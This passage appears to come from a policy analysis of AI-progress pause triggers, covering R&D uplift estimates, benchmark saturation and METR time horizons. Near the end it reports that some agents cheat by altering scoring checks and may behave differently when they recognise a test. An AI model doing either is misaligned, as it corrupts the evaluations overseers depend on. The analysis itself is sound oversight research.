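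His colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa has put too much weight on one number. Rush thinks more generally that in the early days of self-improving AI "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might be of very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. On Kwa's simplest formula, that would mean an uplift of about 1.6.

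Other readers had similar doubts. One guessed that AI writes 50% to 100% more lines than people do for the same function, including unnecessary tests. Another suspected that most of the new code goes into products for customers. A developer who uses coding agents reported a bottleneck like the one Amdahl's law describes. The team could test many more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often.

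After these discounts, Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5. He notes that uplift would be higher if AI also helped with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, uplift would reach 3.22 in the Cobb-Douglas case. The merged-code figure is good evidence that AI has made Anthropic's researchers substantially more productive, but the disputes over code quality are large enough that uplift could be above or below 2.

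### Does doubling progress require broad abilities?

One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected partners in April, Anthropic says that a narrowly skilled model could in principle reach this threshold without being able to replace most researchers. It considers this unlikely because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models. It expects that AI would need either abilities broad enough to replace many senior researchers and engineers, or extreme specialised abilities in the core areas of AI R&D. Anthropic says such specialised abilities would be readily apparent.

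Part of the argument is that speeding up researchers does not speed up progress by the same amount. They also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this less than doubled the pace of progress. It thought that doubling the pace would take about ten times as much uplift, or a roughly 40-fold increase in productivity. By October, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, according to Globaia.

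Others think a much smaller uplift would be enough. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that suggests about 8. Kwa gets 3.5 using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. Under Amdahl's law, AI would have to be able to do at least 97.5% of researchers' work to give an uplift of 40, but only a little over 70% to give an uplift of 3.5. Anthropic's case for breadth is therefore very strong if its own estimate of the uplift needed is right, but weaker if the lower estimates are.

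The elasticity formula shows how much faster AI would have to make its share of the work to reach an uplift of 3.5:

| Share of work AI can do | ε = 0 | ε = 0.61 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | impossible | impossible | 66 times |
| 60% | impossible | 14 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 4.9 times | 4.2 times | 4.0 times |

The top row supports Anthropic's view of specialised abilities. A model that can do only 30% of the work has to do it extraordinarily fast, and even that is enough only if its work can replace other work fairly easily. The middle row is harder to reconcile with the argument. A model that did 60% of researchers' work 8 or 14 times faster could double progress while people still set every direction and judged every important result. It could not replace a senior researcher, and its abilities might look like ordinary improvement in coding and running experiments. METR (2026)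 similarly objected to an earlier Anthropic report, which it thought overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

The same table shows how a trigger based on a coding score can fail. Suppose a government wants to stop development when uplift reaches 3.5. Its advisers believe that AI can do 60% of the work and that ε is 0.61, so they choose the score that corresponds to a 14-fold speed-up. If ε is really 0, the trigger will be a false alarm, because uplift can't exceed 2.5 until AI learns to do more of the work. If ε is 1, the trigger will fire too late, since an eightfold speed-up would have been enough. And if AI learns to do 90% of the work, a coding speed-up of only fivefold will push uplift past 3.5 while the score is still far below the trigger.

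## How long does a benchmark stay informative?

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some of its tasks right and others wrong. Many benchmarks now stay at that stage for less than two years, so a trigger based on a test score may be useful only briefly.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the life cycle of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics. Random guessing scores about 25%. The best model of 2020, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, and AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

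### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and too close together to be told apart reliably. If scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, because a better kind of model may spread them out again.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the gap that chance could produce on a test of n questions:

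SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. GPQA Diamond is a 198-question version of the graduate-level science test on which experts were still ahead in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists six models' scores on it. The best is 96.0% and the fifth best is 93.7%, so SE is 8.3 percentage points, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.93.

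The usual formula for the standard error divides by n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. As a result, GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as only 14. With the usual formula, its saturation index would be 0.34. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the usual formula to all their benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation band (there are five), but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any count of saturated benchmarks.

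They applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks and looked at 14 properties that might explain the results. They counted 29 of the benchmarks as saturated. The share rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors when they analysed the properties together. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, since the same gap counts for more on a test with more questions. The 43% may be the most worrying figure for a trigger, because it means that a new test has a substantial chance of saturating within two years.

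Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference, nor did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

### How fast have recent tests filled up?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects from freelancing platforms, and people compare the AI's work with a human professional's (Epoch AI, *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, 2026). The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were only about two months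 older.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appear to have risen even faster. Problems in its top tier, Tier 4, can take a specialist several days. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June.

But Epoch AI released a second version of the test in between, on 12 June, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, as its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports. In October 2025, it had known of errors in only 2% and had cautiously assumed 10%. Scores on both versions show how much the repair mattered. GPT-5 Pro's scores on the old version come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* collects several of the others.

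| Model | Released | Old Tier 4 | New Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 40% (Pro version) | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | – | 100% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were corrected and another seven removed. If correct answers to all 19 were marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%. Such errors lower a strong model's score much more than a weak one's, because the weak model would have failed most of those problems anyway. That would explain why GPT-5.5 gained far more between versions than GPT-5 Pro, although the two GPT-5.5 scores come from different variants of the model. GPT-5 Pro's small gain may also have another cause, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath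 Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that the amount of text models could use while working increased tenfold in November 2025.

The repair accounts for only part of the rise. On the new version alone, the score went from 20% to 88% between models released eight months apart. This was faster than the people who ran the test expected. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that when the record on FrontierMath was 50%, they thought the benchmark would saturate in the next year or two.

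ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar environments, stayed informative for about six months. It came out in March 2026, and in September OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, against 7.8% for its previous model. As Willison points out, Astra got that score with OpenAI's own scaffold, the software that manages a model's memory and tools during a test. With the standard scaffold, it scored 62.7%. Whether Astra set off a trigger at 80% would therefore have depended on which scaffold was used.

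### Why scores rise slowly, then fast, then slowly

Most tests have many tasks of roughly similar difficulty and a few that are much easier or harder. A weak model fails nearly all of the tasks, so a small improvement adds little to its score. Once models can solve the typical task, the same improvement adds a lot. After that, only the hardest tasks and the faulty ones are left unsolved.

The logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, describes this pattern. If a model gets a share p of tasks right, its odds of success are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A score of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 10% is −2.2 and 90% is +2.2. Suppose that models gain 0.5 log-odds a month and that a new one comes out every two months:

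| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Progress is steady here, but the score seems to take off around month 6 and stall around month 12. It takes about nine months (4.4 / 0.5) to go from 10% to 90%. In the middle of the range, it rises about 24 points in two months, for example from 38% to 62%. A trigger set at 60% could therefore be well out of reach at one reading and already passed at the next.

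A rate of 0.5 a month is realistic for some recent tests. On the new version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the rise from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 was about 0.4 a month. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose by only about 0.25 a month over its first 13 months, but the last step, from 21% to 41%, was about 0.5 a month.

At that rate, a model that scores 50% is less than three months away from a trigger at 80%, and one that scores 5% is less than nine months away. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the relevant safety practices take over two years to prepare. Two years before models reached 80%, they would be solving about one task in 40,000, which no practical test could distinguish from zero. Two years' warning would therefore have to come from easier tests or from a forecast.

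Converting scores to log-odds makes forecasting easier because steady progress appears as a straight line, but the converted scores are precise only in the middle of the range. At the same rate of progress, going from 20 to 21 correct answers on a 41-problem test represents about six days, while going from 39 to 40 represents about six weeks, even though a single lucky answer could make the difference.

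### What does 60% mean?

A score puts models in order, but it does not say how much more capable one is than another. Suppose three models take three tests that differ only in difficulty, with each test 2 log-odds harder than the one before:

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 65% | 20% | 3% |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Model Z | 97% | 80% | 35% |

The models rank in the same order on every test. But from X to Y to Z, progress seems to slow down on the easy test, stay constant on the medium one and speed up on the hard one. A trigger at 60% would catch all three models on the easy test, only Z on the medium test and none on the hard test.

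Log-odds remove this distortion because the example assumes that the logistic curve is correct, but it may not be correct for real tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the scores of six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Measured in log-odds, progress on MMLU went with about the same amount of progress on MMLU-Pro (a ratio of 0.98). The ratio was 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Whether the two tests show the same amount of improvement therefore depends on the scale, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which scale is right. The units of Epoch AI's capabilities index also depend on the assumed curve.

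Even a perfect measure of ability on tests would not show how much research AI can automate, because the value of a given success rate depends on the work. If an agent suggests ways to speed up training and researchers can check them quickly, one good idea in twenty may be very useful. If it supervises a training run that costs millions, a 95% success rate may be too low to leave it unattended.

A model can also score very differently on two tests in the same field. GPT-6 Astra got 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but solved only two of 68 problems in its official run on a test of unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, MindStudio reports. Repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in computing, raised the total to five. Mathematicians could learn little from either score about how much of their work Astra could do.

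To learn how much AI research a benchmark score of 60% corresponds to, someone has to observe how much research models with that score do inside AI companies. This is only possible for scores that models have already reached. Pause triggers are usually set at scores no model has reached yet, so the people who set them have to guess how much research those models will do.

### Can new tests keep up?

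The obvious response to saturation is to write harder tests. Anson Ho, host of Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, says most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two, while building one can cost millions of dollars. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, says the traditional recipe for benchmarks is obsolete. It called for text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts could do in several hours and better than AI. He sees plenty of room for tests that drop one of these requirements, but they take more time and money to make.

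Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark because its developers have to pay people to do them and time how long they take. METR, whose suite of timed software tasks is close to its ceiling, pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At that rate, timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000, and many experienced programmers would have to take a month off from their jobs.

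Tests of AI R&D are also hard to make realistic. Realistic experiments need a lot of expensive chips, and Epoch AI notes that the most important research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't observe it. A test designer may therefore not know what a realistic task looks like.

Models can also improve while a test is still being built. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI built MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before he released it. One of those tasks was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

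Burnham and Adamczewski are nevertheless fairly optimistic. They argue that people will pay more for good tests as AI becomes more important, and that AI helps build them. Adamczewski's rough guess is that it doubles his own speed. Burnham recommends trying a few sample tasks before spending six months on a test that may be too easy. He also says that as long as someone can find a useful task that AI fails at, they can make a benchmark from it.

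Some new tests have much higher ceilings. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems announced in September 2026 that were still unsolved in August. In other tests, a model has to make a program run as fast as possible, so there is no fixed maximum score. Burnham adds that even a saturated test is useful, because it shows that models can now do those tasks.

New tests can keep researchers from losing track of AI progress. They can show which model is best and what it still can't do, even if each test stays informative for only a year. They are less helpful for a pause trigger, which has to name a test and a score in advance and may need to last for several years.

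### What replacement does to a threshold

Suppose that in early 2026 several governments had agreed to pause AI development when a model reached 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 40% on the old version of the test, which would not have triggered a pause. In June, the standard GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected version. The governments would then have had to decide whether a correction to the test could trigger a pause, even though the model was already on sale. If they had set the threshold at 70%, errors in the old version might have kept any model from reaching it, however capable.

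The parties could agree in advance to convert the old threshold by testing the same models on both versions of the benchmark. Costa compared two versions of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, using the seven models with results on both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A trigger set at eight times a reference model's time horizon would therefore become about 12 times on the new version, though anything from 8 to 18 times would fit the data.

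More models would narrow the range. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in how fast the two scales rise would take 23 to 31 models with scores on both tests. The models would also have to be spread across the range of scores, including scores near the threshold. The comparison has to happen before the old test saturates, because after that the strongest models all score about the same on it, and their results are of little use for converting one scale to the other.

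In slides presenting their study in June 2026, Akhtar and Reuel warn that regulators often can't update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go stale. The full paper recommends that benchmark makers state from the start when they will revise or retire a benchmark. A pause agreement would need a similar rule and someone with the authority to apply it, because a company close to the threshold would have a strong interest in a lenient conversion to the new benchmark.

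Governments could avoid converting the threshold to a new test by keeping the original test in force, despite its faults. If the threshold was well below the test's ceiling, the trigger would fire before the test saturated, so the saturation wouldn't matter. Governments would then need a new test only if they decided that the alarm was false because models could pass the old test without coming close to automating research. In that case, converting the old threshold would repeat the mistake, so they would have to make a new judgement about where the danger begins.

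## When would a trigger set on task length fire?

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that it is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The measure has no maximum score, so a threshold on it could outlast any one set of tasks. METR publishes the best-known series of time horizon estimates, and a 2026 proposal would use them as a pause trigger. AI development would halt once an independent body judged that the 50% time horizon had passed two months.

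The proposal would replace OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI. Its author chose two months because a good researcher, working without AI, needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. The author admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but cares more about having some concrete commitment. At the rate horizons were growing, the author expected the world to have about two years to prepare.

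### How METR measures a time horizon

For much of 2026, METR took its readings from a suite of 228 tasks, which it introduced that January in *Time Horizon 1.1*. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

METR measures how long a task takes people by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours count as four hours, not five. Where METR has no reliable attempts, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task.

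An AI agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success, P, to the logarithm of the human time:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, log₂(h / t) is zero and P is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 80% on the same curve.

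METR's first readings for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.37, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Human time for the task | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours | 333 hours (two working months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 90% | 80% | 58% | 37% | 16% |

The last figure extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR had, but it shows how gradual the curve is. If it holds, a model with a horizon of 14.5 hours can already do about one in six two-month tasks, and capabilities would not jump when the measured horizon crosses 333 hours.

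Even when a task is as long as a model's 50% horizon, the model's chance of completing it may be far from 50%. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that ran the agent many times on each task would therefore gain a lot on some tasks and nothing on others.

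### From a reading to a date

At 2,000 working hours a year, two months of work is about 333 hours. How long a model series takes to reach a horizon of that length depends on its starting horizon and how fast the horizon doubles.

The starting point was uncertain from the outset. METR's first reading for Opus 4.6 came with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the corrected reading as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR.)

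Going from 12 hours to 333 takes log₂(333 / 12) = 4.8 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 17 months, and at 7 months each it is 34. Counting from February 2026, the dates are:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | 2.3 | October 2026 | June 2027 |
| 12 hours | 4.8 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 5.3 hours | 6.0 | November 2027 | July 2029 |

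Given the interval alone, the trigger could fire at any point in a 13-month period at the faster rate, or in a period of more than two years at the slower one. The March correction moved the central date by only a month, but the model had not changed.

An agreement would also have to define whether a month means only working hours or every hour on the calendar. Two calendar months contain about 1,460 hours, and counting all of them would add 2.1 doublings, or nearly eight months at the faster rate. The total would then be about 25 months, close to the two years that the proposal's author expected. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to prefer this definition because it would delay the trigger.

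### Why nobody could have read the trigger in early 2026

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The proposed threshold is 21 times that length. If a model had passed the threshold that spring, METR could have said only that the model was above 16 hours.

METR had too few long tasks. Its suite contained 31 that should take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. Cotra, who calls the benchmark nearly saturated, counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably.

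When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than nearly all those in the data. The curve is so shallow that a small change in the results then moves the crossing a long way. With β at 0.37, a model that succeeds at 53% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 10 hours. The horizon is 15 hours at 58% and 26 hours at 65%. An increase from 58% to 65% would bring the trigger forward by about three months at the faster doubling rate.

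Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR doubled the number of long tasks in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But to measure directly whether a model has reached a two-month trigger, testers would need tasks that take people about two months. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at such a task would cost about $16,700, and three attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost about $1 million.

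Running the AI could cost even more. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having its agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Six runs at that price on each of 20 tasks would cost $2.4 million for each model tested.

### Which doubling time?

METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. If horizons grow at these rates from 12 hours in February 2026, the trigger would fire in September 2028, October 2027 or April 2027, respectively.

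The date when the trigger fires also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's old suite and 131 days on the new one, though the two sets of models differ slightly. The gap between these doubling times moves the trigger date by more than five months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it added them without a rigid rule for choosing them.

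*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

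Growth could also speed up if AI contributes more to its own development. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the 4.8 doublings would take 14 months instead of 17. When METR compared possible trends for models released up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted better than linear or faster-than-exponential growth, but that comparison came before most of the growth that matters here.

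### What if the trigger required 80%?

The proposal uses the 50% horizon, but a government might reasonably want to know when AI can do two-month projects fairly dependably. The first measurement of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was just over an hour, which is 8.3 doublings short of two months. An 80% trigger would fire around August 2028 if horizons double every 3.6 months, or at the end of 2030 if they double every seven.

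METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the delay between them should stay roughly constant, at about 14 months on the faster rate. If their ratio also held, a model with an 80% horizon of two months would have a 50% horizon of more than two years of work. Waiting for the 80% horizon to reach the trigger would be hard to defend if the worry is acceleration, because a company can make good use of an agent that fails half the time when its failures are easy to spot.

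A stricter standard would be harder to measure. METR says it would need many more tasks to estimate a 99% horizon, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are difficult to get. A few broken tasks would also distort the result much more.

### The readings of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones did, and more open-ended tasks, some requiring judgement, on which models were weaker.

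GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that AI can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) attributes these figures to The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, so they are second-hand and rounded.

Starting from 40 hours, task length must double 3.1 times to reach the two-month threshold. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the trigger would fire in August 2027, 11 months after Astra's release. If each takes seven months, it would fire in the middle of 2028. The calculation from February gave July 2027 at the faster rate, so the new suite has hardly changed the central date. The agreement is partly luck, since "about a work week" could mean 30 hours or 50, and that difference moves the date by nearly three months at the faster rate.

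A trigger that fires in August 2027 would leave much less than the two years or more that Clymer and colleagues think most safety practices need. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a warning two years before the trigger would have to come when the horizon was only 3.3 hours. GPT-5, released in August 2025, measured 3.6 hours on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. So anyone who wanted two years to prepare for a two-month horizon would have had to start in the summer of 2025.

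Forecasts have also underestimated how fast the time horizon would grow. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she thought that prediction was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. By September, Astra's reading of about a work week had reached the top of her January range, though on a different task suite.

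### Is every doubling the same size?

All these dates assume that going from 40 hours to 80 is as big a step for AI as going from 4 minutes to 8. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so half-hour tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

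The finding casts doubt on the fastest growth rates. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Between those two releases, models passed through most of the range where longer tasks are not much harder, so part of the apparent speed-up since 2024 may reflect that range and not faster progress.

However, models have kept up the pace since the flat stretch. Task length rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 40 hours for Astra in September 2026, which is about 3.5 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months. The two measurements come from different suites, so this is a rough check, but it somewhat supports a date in 2027 over one in late 2028.

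Task length may stop being a meaningful measure beyond a week or two of work. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on the last. But a month-long software project is fairly easy to divide, and a year-long one should nearly always be divisible. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to do projects of almost any length, with some agents managing others.

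Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. But it might work for a large class of software projects. The measured task length could then jump from 80 hours to far beyond 333 in a single release, and the trigger would fire without any earlier sign in the trend. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need, so that a project would count as long only if it can't be divided up.

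### What else moves a reading

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on one or two attempts or on a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the measured times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful attempts alone underestimate the length of tasks that some experts fail.

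The effects on the trigger date, at one doubling every 3.6 months, are as follows:

| Change | Effect on the reading | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's regularization fix, Opus 4.6 | 17% lower | 1 month later |
| Taking failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher | 1–2 months earlier |
| New tasks and test software, GPT-5 | 55% higher | 2 months earlier |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4 months earlier or later |
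| 80% success instead of 50%, Opus 4.6 | 14 times lower | 14 months later |

A relative threshold would be safer than an absolute one because the trend is more stable than the level. Governments could set it at 28 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, which equals two months if the 12-hour reading is right. An error that lengthened all the human times by the same factor would cancel out. Random error in the reading for Opus 4.6 would still affect the threshold, and the threshold would fail if the error in human times grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, since METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

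People finish tasks sooner with AI help, so the tasks look shorter and the measured horizons are lower. METR allowed AI help on some of its research-engineering tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a different set of machine-learning tasks, instead uses a median AI researcher working without AI as its standard. The two-month proposal is also based on a researcher without AI, so the trigger would fire somewhat late if horizons were measured on tasks where people had AI help.

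The choice of scaffold can also raise or lower a score. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect, a widely used alternative. On the old tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, and the difference in its success rate was too large to be chance. On the new tasks, the two horizons were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes. The effect can be much bigger when a developer uses its own scaffold, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

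The limit on tokens matters more as tasks get longer. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that tests with hundreds of runs can't give an agent the resources a company would devote to one important project. An agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a rate limit or a web form it can't operate. Both problems lower the measured task length and delay the trigger.

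Other problems push readings up. Kapoor and colleagues note that test questions often leak into training data, word for word or as close paraphrases. Even without a leak, developers may train models on tasks very similar to those in a test, because a task defined precisely enough to score automatically is also easy to train on.

Some agents cheat, for example by altering the scoring check instead of solving the problem. METR looks for cheating using other AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers, who decide whether to rescore a run. With six runs of each of 31 long tasks, about nine runs make up five percentage points of the success rate. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that is roughly the difference between a horizon of 15 hours and one of 10. A few disputed decisions could therefore determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Models are also increasingly able to tell what kind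 of test they are taking, according to research listed in METR's *Notes*, and might behave differently because of it.

The most serious gap may be the models that outsiders haven't measured. METR publishes a model's horizon only after the model is public, and it doesn't test every release. In May 2026 it had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A full evaluation also typically takes at least one to two weeks. If a company uses each new model internally for three months before release, its best internal model could reach a horizon of two months when the best public one is still at 187 hours. Without access to unreleased models, the independent body in the proposal would detect the trigger almost one doubling late.

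### Two months of which work?

A two-month horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that AI can do whatever a researcher does in two months. METR says its horizons come close to what a new hire or outside contractor could do. An experienced professional who already knows the project would finish many of the tasks sooner. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it automatically.

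Both differences would tend to make the trigger fire before AI can write a conference paper as well as a good researcher. That would be a false alarm if the trigger was meant to detect that ability. The proposal's author might accept it, having worried that two months was already too permissive.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because that work can be trivially split up.

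Horizons differ widely between kinds of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. On tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, Kapoor and colleagues report horizons 10 to 100 times shorter than on text tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a trigger set on those tasks would fire one to two years later than one set on text tasks. By contrast, Cotra thought in March 2026 that agents could already do more than 100 hours of work on certain extremely well-specified software projects, while the measured horizon was 12 hours.

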